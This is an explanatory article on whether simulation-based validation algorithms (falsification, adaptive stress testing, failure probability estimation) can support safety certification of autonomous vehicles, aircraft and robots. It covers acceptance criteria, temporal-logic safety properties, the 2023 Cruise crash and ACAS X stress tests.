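# Can whole-system validation algorithms support safety certification of autonomous vehicles and robots?

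## What validation algorithms produce and what a certificate states

A validation algorithm runs a complete autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, a pilotless aircraft or a mobile robot, in a simulator and searches for situations in which the system fails. Some of these algorithms also estimate how often failures would occur. Developers use them because road and flight tests happen late in the design process, cost a lot and put people at risk. Certification is a formal decision by an authority or an accredited body that a product or process meets stated requirements. In March 2022, a leading researcher in the field said that the algorithms could not yet be the sole basis for such a decision.

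*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) catalogues validation algorithms and compares nine software tools. Cyber-physical systems are those in which software and machinery interact over time, such as cars, aircraft and planetary rovers. Anthony Corso, then a postdoctoral scholar at Stanford and executive director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, discussed the survey in Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022). He said that whole-system algorithms "in and of themselves" were "insufficient to put a formal stamp of approval on them just yet".

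The word "them" could mean the vehicles or the algorithms, though the article's paraphrase (the researchers "can't yet put the stamp of approval on any of the options") suggests the algorithms. Both readings mean much the same to someone deciding whether to approve a vehicle, because in either case a clean result from one of these algorithms is not enough. But "in and of themselves" allows the algorithms to be one part of a larger body of evidence, and just before that remark Corso had named a method to use alongside them, compositional validation, which means testing components separately and using the results to judge the whole. The judgement is an expert's opinion given in an interview, not an experimental finding, and the survey's conclusion contains no such judgement.

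### What the algorithms work on and what they return

Corso and colleagues build every validation problem from the same four parts. The system under test is the vehicle or robot with its software. The environment is the simulated world around it. Disturbances are whatever the test may vary in that world. A Stanford AI Lab blog post that accompanied the survey lists sensor noise, the behaviour of other road users and the weather as examples. The safety property states precisely what must never happen during a run. For two aircraft, it might state that they must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally while less than 100 feet apart vertically.

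At each time step of a run, the algorithm picks a disturbance, the simulator moves the world forward, and the vehicle reacts. With the vehicle and the simulator held fixed, the sequence of disturbances $x$ determines the sequence of states, $s = f(x)$. The run is a failure if $s$ violates the safety property $\psi$. Engineers usually also build a model $p(x)$ of how likely each sequence of disturbances is in the real environment, using recorded data or expert judgement.

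The survey sorts the algorithms by three tasks:

- Falsification looks for any $x$ at all for which $f(x)$ violates $\psi$.
- Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing $x$ with the highest $p(x)$.
- Failure probability estimation computes $P_{\text{fail}}$, the chance that a run drawn from $p(x)$ ends in a violation.

How useful each answer is depends on the machine. In the 2022 interview, Corso associated plain falsification with aviation, where the aim is to find any way a system might fail. He thought engineers would learn too little from it about a car in city traffic, since some freak situation will always cause a crash. It is more useful there to know which crashes are likely and how likely they are.

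One counterexample is enough to refute a safety property, which no finite number of clean runs can establish. Corso and colleagues therefore describe a system as "deemed safe" if the search found no failure after adequate exploration of the disturbances, or if the estimated failure probability is below an acceptable threshold. The algorithm cannot determine what counts as "adequate" or "acceptable". The Stanford AI Lab post lists among the open problems how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when no failure has been found.

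### Why not prove it instead?

In the survey, verification means proving that a system meets its requirements, and validation means making sure that it does its intended job in the place where it will operate. Researchers don't apply this distinction consistently. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) points out that the verification literature often classes falsification as verification, because falsification searches for counterexamples to formal requirements, while the black-box literature classes it as validation. Anyone reading a test report therefore has to look at what the team did, not at which label it used.

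The distinction between black-box and white-box methods is clearer. A black-box method feeds inputs to the system and observes the outputs. A white-box method uses knowledge of the system's internals. The most ambitious white-box method is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of the system satisfies a property in every case the model allows. A successful proof covers even the cases that no tester thought of. Black-box testing would need a prohibitive, possibly infinite, number of runs to achieve the same coverage.

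Proving a property of a whole vehicle is difficult for several reasons. "The car shall not hit a pedestrian" is a property of the car and the pedestrian together, so the proof needs a mathematical model of pedestrians, who are hard to model. There are also many cases to cover. If a simulated pedestrian can take one of five steps every tenth of a second, a ten-second crossing has about $10^{70}$ possible paths. Symbolic methods can handle whole sets of states together instead of checking each path separately. But many of the operations are NP-complete, as roboticlab.eu's *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy* explains, so in practice the computing time can increase very rapidly as the model grows.

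Neural networks make formal verification harder. Researchers have proved properties of small networks, including ones for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. But Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, found that formal verifiers are slow, work only on small networks of a simple type, and do not scale to the models that real aircraft would use. Corso and colleagues likewise consider networks with millions or billions of parameters too large to verify formally.

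Proof works better on a small part with a narrow job. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes an autonomous inspection robot with a dedicated safety function. Its developers used a model checker, a program that exhaustively explores the states of a model, to verify that this function met its formalised requirements. The resulting guarantee covers only the safety function, not the rest of the robot's behaviour, and it holds only as far as the model matches the machine.

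### Two meanings of "formal"

In computer science, "formal" means mathematical, and a certificate can be a mathematical result that no official has to sign. For example, *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) describes verification as providing "formal certificates of correctness". The "statistical certification" in that paper's title is weaker, a bound on an error that holds with a stated confidence, and it doesn't need an official's signature either.

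Corso's "formal stamp of approval" makes most sense as official approval, not a mathematical proof. "Just yet" would be an odd way to describe the lack of a proof, because black-box algorithms give up proof in order to handle large systems. They might, however, come to support an official approval. Proof and approval are also separate in practice, since a verified controller has no legal standing until an authority accepts the proof as evidence, and an authority may approve a vehicle without any proof.

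### Who approves what

Road vehicles have two main legal routes to market. Under type approval, which the European Union uses, a government authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. By granting approval, the authority states that it has found the type to comply with a list of regulations. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the manufacturer needs no approval before sale. It legally declares that its product meets the federal safety standards and is responsible for that declaration afterwards.

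Third-party certification comes from an independent body and is usually based on a published standard. A product certificate states that a product meets the standard. A component certificate states that a part, such as a sensor, meets it, but does not cover how the part behaves once built into a vehicle. A process certificate states that a company develops its products in a prescribed way. This may make dangerous faults rarer, but the certificate does not quantify the failures of any one machine. Machine learning fits badly with the existing standards. Perez Cerrolaza (2023) lists difficulties at nearly every stage, from writing a correct and complete specification to testing, and reports that because of them AI techniques have not been recommended for safety-critical use.

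In aviation, the approval comes from a government agency, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). According to Durand and colleagues, certification there aims to ensure that hardware, software and processes follow defined requirements and that the probability of failure is very low. The agencies recognise acceptable methods rather than dictating them, and each applicant agrees with the agency on which to use. Under the usual software guidance, developers should trace every requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of that code and the test results. This tracing fails for a neural network, because training sets its parameters and no single parameter corresponds to a requirement.

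A failure probability estimated by a black-box algorithm could make up for some of what is lost. Durand and colleagues, two of whom worked at the autonomous-aircraft company Xwing, base their proposal for certifying learned components on such an estimate. They report that EASA, which issues the certificates, considers the estimate necessary but not sufficient and wants further evidence of the model's performance. This position is close to Corso's.

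### What was on the shelf, and what has come since

Stanford HAI's article reported that only two of nine tools went beyond falsification. One finds the most likely failures and the other estimates the probability of failure, so only the second could supply a failure probability if approval requires one. The survey's own comparison supports this count.

| Tool | Tasks | Technique | Availability in the survey |
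|---|---|---|---|
| S-TaLiRo | Falsification | Optimisation | Open source |
| Breach | Falsification | Optimisation | Open source |
| RRT-Rex | Falsification | Path planning | Not public |
| FalStar | Falsification | Optimisation and reinforcement learning | Open source |
| falsify | Falsification | Reinforcement learning | Not public |
| AST Toolbox | Falsification, most-likely failure | Reinforcement learning | Open source |
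| Reactis | Falsification | Proprietary | Commercial |
| TestWeaver | Falsification | Proprietary | Commercial |
| TrustworthySearch API | Falsification, failure probability | Importance sampling | Commercial |

The article called the nine tools "currently available for use", but RRT-Rex and falsify had no public release. It also called them "tested", but Corso and colleagues only compared their features. The survey does report one head-to-head trial, a 2019 competition in which four of the tools were used on six benchmark problems. The program falsify did best, and after training it needed only one simulation on some problems. The competition measured how fast a tool finds a failure that exists. Assessing a mature vehicle is harder because failures are rare.

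The survey calls failure probability estimation "important for acceptance and certification", but in 2021 only one of the nine tools offered it. That tool was a commercial product for autonomous vehicles with a proprietary sampling method, so an assessor would have had little information about how it produced its estimate.

That gap has narrowed. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, released an open-source package that performs all three tasks. It fits a statistical model to a small number of compute-intensive simulations and estimates the failure probability from that model, which takes much less compute to run. Along the way, it finds individual failures and identifies the most likely among them. The team tested it on a neural network that detects runways, varying the aircraft's glide slope angle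 and distance from the runway and recording whether the network missed the runway in the simulated image. They wrote that they were using the method to supplement FAA certification of the machine-learning components of an autonomous cargo aircraft. That use covers components rather than the whole aircraft, and a runway detector with two varying inputs is a much simpler system than a car in traffic.

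Research more generally has shifted towards estimating probabilities. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) gives the reason: falsification methods tend to settle on a single failure and leave the rest unexplored. Insurers can use such estimates too. In its listing with the start-up investor Y Combinator, Valgo says it offers insurers simulated loss estimates for autonomous trucks and robots, which have hardly any claims history. An insurer can charge more when an estimate is doubtful, which puts it in an easier position than a regulator.

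The field will also soon have a standard textbook, *Algorithms for Validation* by Mykel Kochenderfer, Sydney Katz, Corso and Robert Moss. MIT Press is due to publish the 442-page book on about 10 November 2026, and a preprint has been available since 2025. Three of its four authors also wrote the survey, but the book is broader and includes formal verification, which the survey left out. According to Penguin Random House's description, it covers falsification, failure probability, formal methods for reachability (working out which states a system can get into), explainability, and runtime monitoring, in which a simpler device watches the main system while it operates.

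Better tools may not remove the limit that Corso described. In Stanford University's *Advancing responsible AI in high-stakes environments*, a 2025 interview, Kochenderfer said of simulation that "you can only help build a safety case". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Corso was speaking of the algorithms "in their current state", but Kochenderfer's reasons depend less on the current tools. There is always another simulation to run, and nothing guarantees that the simulator included everything.

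## Defining the safety claim and the acceptable risk

Before an algorithm can test whether a car is safe, engineers have to define safety in terms a program can check. They first specify the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, places, times, weather and other conditions that the system has to handle. They also need a safety property, which defines what counts as a failure. Finally, they set an acceptance criterion, the level of risk below which the system counts as safe enough.

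The manufacturer usually chooses the ODD. A narrow ODD makes the safety claim easier to support but the car less useful. The EU's type-approval rules for automated driving systems (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426) require the car to recognise conditions such as rain, fog, time of day and type of road, and to come to a controlled stop when it reaches the edge of its ODD.

An ODD description will also have gaps. In *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads*, Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir (2019) call the discovery of requirements "necessarily incomplete", partly because the real world keeps changing. They class an incomplete ODD description as a defect. If nobody thought to include electric scooters, the simulator will contain none, so no search will find a crash with one.

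### Writing the safety property as a formula

Safety properties could be written in plain English, but Corso and colleagues report that engineers often prefer formal languages, which are less ambiguous and which a program can evaluate. A widely used one is signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. In this notation, the aircraft-separation rule from the previous section becomes:

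$$\Box_{[0,\infty]}\,\neg\,(d_h < 500 \land d_v < 100)$$

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- $d_h$ and $d_v$ are the horizontal and vertical distances between the aircraft, in feet. Each inequality is either true or false at any given moment.
- $\land$ means "and", so the bracket is true only when both distances are too small at the same moment.
- $\neg$ means "not".
- $\Box$ means "always", and its subscript gives the period, here from the start of the run onwards without end.

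One aircraft may therefore fly directly above another ($d_h = 0$) as long as at least 100 feet separate them vertically. If the formula used "or" instead of "and", this would violate it, as would much ordinary air traffic.

A second operator, $\Diamond$, means "eventually". The survey's example is $\Diamond_{[0,100]}(d_{\text{goal}} < 10)$, which means the vehicle must come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds. Requirements like this matter because a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies many no-collision properties. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, make the same point about overly cautious driving, which increases safety but reduces mobility.

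A formula can also yield a number, called its robustness, that measures how close a run came to failure. For the aircraft rule it is

$$\rho = \min_t \max\big(d_h(t) - 500,\; d_v(t) - 100\big).$$

At each moment, the program takes the larger of the two margins, because one adequate distance is enough. The lowest of these values over the run is its robustness. If the aircraft are 700 feet apart horizontally and 40 vertically at the worst moment, the margins are 200 and −60, so the robustness is 200 and the run passes. If they are 450 and 40 feet apart, the robustness is −50 and the run fails. Search algorithms use robustness to move towards failure, but Corso and colleagues point out that quantities with larger values can dominate it.

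### How much risk to accept

Aviation uses an absolute rate. According to the training firm Sassofia (2024), European guidance for large aeroplanes limits the average probability of a catastrophic failure condition to $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. A failure this unlikely is not expected to happen during the whole operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the limit comes from an overall objective of less than one accident in 10 million hours, or $10^{-7}$ per hour. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. Designers must also assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however improbable that is.

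A footnote in the EU's rules for automated vehicles also gives an absolute rate, $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation, as an "indicative" criterion for bringing these systems to market. Comparing this rate with aviation's $10^{-9}$ is misleading, because the aviation figure covers one failure condition rather than a whole vehicle. The EU rate also differs from the other $10^{-7}$ figure, which counts accidents rather than deaths.

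The footnote does not bind manufacturers, who set their own criteria and may use other measures if they can justify them. In its guidance, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) lists injury rate, collision rate and energy of impact as possible measures. The JRC derives the $10^{-7}$ figure from aggregated data on current EU road accidents, and notes that those data do not reflect how competent, careful drivers perform or what current technology can do. The regulation requires manufacturers to consider both driver performance and current technology where data exist, so meeting $10^{-7}$ may not be enough. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended other parts of the rules but did not change the footnote.

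A second kind of criterion compares the car with human drivers. This is easier to explain to the public, but the comparison depends heavily on which crashes one counts. Using British figures for 2016, Koopman and colleagues calculated one police-reported accident every 2.4 million miles and one insurance claim every 75,000 miles, a rate about 32 times as high. They suggested that autonomous vehicles should have at most half the human collision rate, because people will probably hold machines to a higher standard than other drivers. They put this target at roughly one incident per 200,000 miles, although half the insurance-claim rate would be one per 150,000.

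The choice of human driver for comparison also matters. An average taken from accident statistics includes drunk and exhausted drivers. The UN and EU rules use a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle as the benchmark, which is stricter but harder to measure because there are no separate crash statistics for such driving. The JRC warns that even ordinary crash data are not simple to break down to match a particular ODD, and that there are few data on the most severe crashes. A variant called GAMAB, a French abbreviation for "globally at least as good", compares a new system with existing or previous systems.

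The EU rules and the automotive standard ISO 26262 use the third criterion, absence of unreasonable risk. This criterion allows some risk to remain, but an algorithm has nothing to compute until someone decides what is unreasonable. Nolte and colleagues found that the UN and EU rules define "unreasonable" risk by comparison with the careful driver, but never define risk or safety. They also describe a dispute over what harm should include. Koopman and Widen argue for considering more than net physical or monetary harm, while Nolte and colleagues think that existing definitions of risk can already cover broader concerns. The dispute matters in practice because a fleet could injure fewer people overall but more pedestrians.

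### From a per-mile target to a crosswalk claim

In an invented example, a driverless car approaches a crosswalk on a city street where a pedestrian is crossing or about to cross. The ODD is city streets with a speed limit of 25 mph, by day or night, without snow. The safety property is $\Box_{[0,T]}(d > 0)$, where $d$ is the distance between car and pedestrian and $T$ is the length of the encounter. The claim is that the car collides with the pedestrian in fewer than 1 in 10 million encounters, or $P_{\text{fail}} < 10^{-7}$.

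*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes "scenario-based" criteria like this one from "global" criteria. A developer can derive the first from the second. Suppose the global target is at most one collision of any kind per 2 million miles, and the developer allots a tenth of that risk to crosswalks. This allows one crosswalk collision per 20 million miles. If the car meets a pedestrian at a crosswalk once every two miles, it has 10 million encounters over that distance. With $R$ as the collision target per mile, $w$ as the share for crosswalks and $e$ as the number of encounters per mile, the limit is

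$$p = \frac{wR}{e} = \frac{0.1 \times (5 \times 10^{-7})}{0.5} = 10^{-7}.$$

Plain counting would take tens of millions of collision-free encounters to support a figure this low. The figure also depends on $e$, which the developer has to measure in the ODD. In a district with five encounters per mile, the same target per mile would require fewer than 1 collision in 100 million encounters. The definition of an encounter matters just as much. If the developer also counts people standing on the pavement who don't intend to cross, the failure probability per encounter drops without any change to the car, and a fixed limit of 1 in 10 million becomes easier to meet.

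A collision limit doesn't limit deaths directly, either. At an average of 20 mph, 20 million miles take a million hours, so the claim allows about one crosswalk collision per million hours. If one in ten of those collisions killed the pedestrian, crosswalk deaths alone would reach the EU's indicative $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) therefore combines the probability of a crash with its severity and with how often the scenario occurs, across all scenarios in the ODD.

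Totals and averages can hide a high risk in particular conditions. Suppose 1% of encounters happen on rainy nights, and the car hits the pedestrian in 50 of every 10 million of those encounters but only 0.4 of every 10 million others. Its overall rate is about 0.9 in 10 million, which meets the claimed limit of 1 in 10 million, even though the risk on a rainy night is 50 times that limit. An assessor who cares about this needs a separate limit for rainy nights.

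### A harm the collision count would miss

The crosswalk property treats every collision alike and does not cover what the car does afterwards. In a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, the car's movement after the collision caused much of the harm. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A fraction of a second later, it moved again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

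Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the causes of the crash. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact. It traced the second movement to the software, which misclassified the impact as a side collision and so pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error then led the software to reject the place where the car had already stopped. Exponent wrote that an attentive human would not have driven on without investigating.

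*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) criticises the car's behaviour before the impact more strongly. The car had accelerated while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, which Koopman considers inconsistent with California's traffic rules. He adds that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact, whereas the car sent its braking command at 0.25 seconds. But the pedestrian landed in the lane at 0.78 seconds. To avoid her, the car would have had to react instantly or to have already slowed when the Nissan hit her, about two seconds earlier, so the argument that the crash was avoidable depends mostly on anticipation.

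In a simulation that ends at first contact, a car that stays put and a car that drags the pedestrian get the same result. A further property could tell them apart:

$$\Box\big(c \Rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,2]}\,\Box_{[0,60]}(v = 0)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the moment of first contact with a person and $v$ is the car's speed. The car must stop within two seconds of contact and then stay still for a minute. The Cruise car stopped after 1.78 seconds but would have failed because it moved again at 1.83 seconds. To check this, the simulation would have to continue past the impact and include a believable model of a person under a car.

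A general instruction to reach a safe state might not have helped. Under EU rules, an automated car must aim to stop after an accident and then perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre". Cruise's car was attempting such a manoeuvre when it dragged the pedestrian. The crash also would not have counted against a target for component failures, because the system's design was inadequate for the situation and Exponent identified no hardware or software failure as the source.

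### Should the claim excuse collisions that others cause?

Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would not have happened if not for the Nissan driver. Koopman calls this "narrowly true", but argues that a robotaxi must respond reasonably to the vast majority of dangers that other people create.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, puts fault into mathematical form. It sets rules for distance and right of way so that a car that obeys them does not cause a collision, given stated assumptions about everyone else. For a car that follows another in the same lane, the minimum gap is

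$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if the result is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are $v_r$ and $v_f$, and $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to $a$ during that time and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$. If the front car hits a wall and stops more abruptly than that, the rear car can obey the rule and still crash into it. IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, deals with assumptions of this kind. It sets out which reasonably foreseeable behaviours of other road users a safety model should consider, but it does not fix the numerical values.

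Such rules let engineers exclude the freak crashes that, as Corso noted, a search in city traffic will always find. RSS also requires a car to avoid a crash that someone else would cause, if it can do so without causing another crash. But a certificate that a car obeys RSS covers only how the car behaves under certain assumptions, and it puts no limit on how many people the car will hit.

Suppose the crosswalk car has 40 collisions in 100 million simulated encounters, and in 35 of those collisions the pedestrian ran out faster than the speed assumed in the model. Excluding those 35 lowers the collision rate from 1 in 2.5 million encounters, which is four times the limit, to 1 in 20 million, which meets the claim. The crosswalk claim, as defined here, counts all 40 collisions, though a developer can use the fault rule to decide which failures to fix first.

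## Searching a simulator for failures

If the car comes close to meeting the crosswalk claim, an engineer who simulates encounters at random will wait a very long time for a crash. Falsification speeds up the search by learning from the runs that did not crash. The algorithm scores each run by how close it came to failure, then changes the disturbances to try to bring later runs closer.

At the crosswalk, the cost can be the smallest distance between car and pedestrian during the run, which is also the robustness of the property $\Box(d > 0)$. Suppose the first simulated pedestrian crosses at a steady pace and the car never comes closer than 6 metres. The algorithm alters the disturbances slightly, so the pedestrian hesitates at the kerb and the smallest distance falls to 3 metres. It keeps these disturbances and varies them further. When the cost reaches zero, the car has hit the pedestrian,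 and the algorithm returns the disturbance sequence as a counterexample.

A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck. Perhaps every small change to the hesitating pedestrian increases the distance, while the car's real weakness is a pedestrian who turns back halfway. Simulated annealing, an old optimisation method, deals with this by sometimes accepting a worse run. It moves from sequence $x$ to sequence $x'$ with probability

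$$\min\big(1,\; e^{-\beta\,[c(x') - c(x)]}\big),$$

where $c$ is the cost and $\beta$ controls how strict the search is. With $\beta = 1$, the algorithm would accept a step from 3 metres back to 4 metres 37% of the time.

### Choosing a method to suit the simulator

Simulated annealing is a form of black-box optimisation, which treats each disturbance sequence as a single point in a very large space. The simulator only has to return a score for each sequence, so a company can have its system tested without revealing the simulator's internal state.

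Tree-based path planning builds a sequence of disturbances one step at a time. One such algorithm, the rapidly-exploring random tree, picks a random target state, finds the nearest state already reached, and applies a disturbance that moves the system from that state towards the target. It then adds the resulting state to the tree. The Stanford AI Lab post describes how this method found failures of an adaptive cruise control system that involved complicated movements by the car in front, which random sampling would rarely produce. It can be difficult to define "nearest" when a state combines positions, speeds and angles.

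Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that picks the next disturbance from the current situation, by rewarding it for causing failures. The policy doesn't have to represent a whole sequence at once, which helps with long runs. Corso and colleagues compare the demands and weaknesses of the methods roughly as follows:

| Method | What the simulator must provide | When to choose it | Main weakness |
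|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box optimisation | A cost for each complete run | The simulator's state is hidden or private | The search space grows exponentially with the length of the run |
| Tree-based path planning | The state at each step and a way to return to earlier states | The state is available and the tester wants to measure coverage | Uncontrolled randomness and long runs |
| Reinforcement learning | A way to reset and advance the simulation, and usually the state | Runs are long or partly random | It may need many runs, and training can be fragile |

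Importance sampling, which makes dangerous runs more common and then corrects for having done so, serves mainly to estimate how often a system fails.

### Adaptive stress testing

Plain falsification may return an implausible failure, such as a pedestrian who sprints, stops and leaps backwards into the car. Adaptive stress testing (AST) instead uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely failure. At each step before the end of a run, the algorithm receives a reward of $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$, the log probability of the disturbance $x_t$ it chose, given the current state $s_t$. It receives nothing further if the run ends in a collision, and a heavy penalty if it doesn't. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) sets this penalty at $-10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,d$, where $d$ is the final distance between car and pedestrian in metres.

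In an invented version with three time steps, at each step the pedestrian walks steadily with probability 0.90, veers towards the car with probability 0.08, or starts running with probability 0.02.

| Pedestrian's three steps | Outcome | Sum of logarithms | Final penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, run, run | Collision | −7.9 | 0 | −7.9 |
| Steady, veer, veer | Collision | −5.2 | 0 | −5.2 |
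| Steady, steady, steady | Car stops 4 m away | −0.3 | −14,000 | −14,000.3 |

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the collisions, the most probable one gets the highest reward. Here the veering pedestrian is 16 times as likely as the running one (0.58% against 0.036%). The penalty has to be large because if it were only the distance, −4, the run without a collision would score −4.3, higher than both crashes. Making the penalty depend on distance also helps the algorithm identify, early in training, which harmless runs came close to a collision.

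Koren and colleagues tested a simulated car that approaches a crosswalk at 25 mph using a simple car-following formula. The search algorithm controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the noise in the car's sensors. Because these quantities vary continuously, the team replaced the log-probability with a score for how far each disturbance was from the expected one. They compared deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the disturbances, with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible choices and explores its promising branches more often. In all three scenarios, the neural network found collisions that were more likely to occur than those found by tree search.

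The neural network's advantage in speed is less certain. In the first scenario, the team reports 800,000 simulation steps for the neural network and 491 million for tree search. But the tree search figure is the average over 100 searches, multiplied by 100 to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search took about 4.9 million steps on average to find a collision. In the second scenario, it took only about 18,500, far fewer than the neural network used.

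The collisions varied in usefulness. In the second scenario, a pedestrian walked into the road at a normal pace, and the car hit them because it ignored anyone who had not yet left the kerb. A designer could fix this by making the car look beyond the edge of the road. In the other two scenarios, the pedestrian turned towards the car, and Koren and colleagues concluded that these crashes revealed nothing for a designer to fix. They suggested searching only for collisions that are the car's fault, which requires a formal definition of fault such as RSS.

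Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the probability of the most likely failure is also an upper limit on the probability of any other failure. This limit applies to each failure separately, so a thousand slightly less likely failures could still add up to a high overall risk. It also holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and they warn that adaptive stress testing can settle on a less likely one.

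### Near-collisions in a prototype of ACAS X

AST began in aviation. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system the FAA was developing to replace TCAS. Both systems track nearby aircraft and tell the pilot to climb, descend or hold level, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision.

The FAA supplied the prototype as a compiled program, so the team could not see its internal state. They therefore let the search choose only the seeds for the simulator's random-number generator. A given seed always produces the same random values, so replaying the seeds that led to a failure recreates it exactly.

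The simulated pilots flew according to a statistical model built from radar data. They obeyed the system's first instruction after a five-second delay and later instructions after three seconds. The sensors had no noise, so the only disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres. A failure was a near mid-air collision, meaning a breach of the aircraft-separation rule from the previous section.

AST found a near-collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 search iterations per encounter, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, using 1,000. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling found none in the same computing time as AST. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near-collision and the search then steered the pilots towards one, so 18% is not a failure rate. Lee and colleagues cite MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests on nearly six million simulated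 encounters, in which the probability of a near-collision was about 1.7 in 10,000 for a later version of ACAS X and 2.2 in 10,000 for TCAS.

Most of the failures required unusual flying, such as a pilot moving sharply against the instruction before obeying it, but one kind pointed to a flaw in the design. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in some three-aircraft encounters every aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then followed the same vertical instruction and gained no separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, so finding it was a good check on the search method, which had no access to the program's internals.

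The team also ran ACAS X and TCAS in parallel on the same seeds and rewarded the search when only one of them failed. Searching from 2,700 starting positions for each kind of failure, it found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. Several paths came from the same start, so it is fairer to compare the number of distinct starting positions, which was 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. Some of the ACAS X failures came from a deliberate trade-off. The new system warns later to give fewer unnecessary alerts, which leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. This weakness isn't visible in the overall figures, on which ACAS X is clearly safer.

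### Sampling many failures and repairing them

A single most-likely failure tells an engineer little about the others. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, draw a varied set of failures instead. If $p_0(y)$ is the probability of conditions $y$ and $J(y)$ is the severity of what happens under them, their algorithm samples conditions in proportion to

$$p_0(y)\,e^{J(y)}.$$

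The sample can therefore include conditions that are fairly common and fairly harmful, as well as ones that are rare and disastrous. The algorithm then adjusts the design to do better on these failures, samples new failures of the adjusted design, and repeats the process.

Dawson and Fan tested this on simulated systems including drone formations, robot search teams and power grids. They compared it with two established approaches, one that optimises directly for bad cases and one that trains on random conditions. For the drones and the grids, the final designs from both older approaches appeared to overcome every predicted failure, but a long tail of failures remained when the researchers tried them on 100,000 random cases. The sampling method predicted the worst cases accurately. MIT News' *MIT engineers are on a failure-finding mission* reports that, in the grid tests, conventional methods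 identified one vulnerable power line, while the new algorithm found that losing a second line as well would cause a complete blackout.

The faster version of the algorithm needs a simulator that can calculate gradients, meaning how a small change in any input would affect the severity. Many industrial simulators can't do this. A slower version works without gradients, and the difference in speed may be modest on small problems, because calculating gradients typically makes the program two to three times slower.

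As the simulation had predicted, a robot arm in a laboratory test knocked over a bottle that it was supposed to push aside. After the repair, the arm succeeded. The test covered only one arm and one task. Dawson and Fan add that the method can find only failures that the simulator models, and that using it requires knowing how likely the various conditions are.

*RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) extended the work to robots that steer by camera, including a one-tenth-scale car. Its method is based on an idea from diffusion models, which many image generators use to turn random noise into a picture in small steps. RADIUM starts with ordinary conditions and gradually gives more weight to severity, so the search is less likely to get stuck on one type of failure. In hardware experiments, the repaired controllers were up to five times as robust.

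RADIUM also addresses the problem that a repaired system may handle every failure found before the repair and still be vulnerable to others. A developer who submits a list of fixed faults as evidence should therefore run a new search on the repaired version.

### When the search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues found no near-collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. They could not tell whether near-collisions were impossible from those starting positions or the search had missed them. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, notes that stress testing in general gives no guarantees.

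Testers can at least measure how thoroughly they have looked. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball that fits into the space of possible tests without containing any test that they ran. In other words, it is the size of the biggest gap. Star discrepancy measures unevenness. It compares the share of tests that fall in a region with that region's share of the total volume, and takes the largest difference. In its usual form, the regions are boxes $B$ with one corner at the origin:

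$$D^* = \max_B \left|\, \frac{\text{tests in } B}{\text{all tests}} - \frac{\text{volume of } B}{\text{total volume}} \,\right|$$

Coverage is then $1 - D^*$, so a value near 1 means that the tests are spread evenly.

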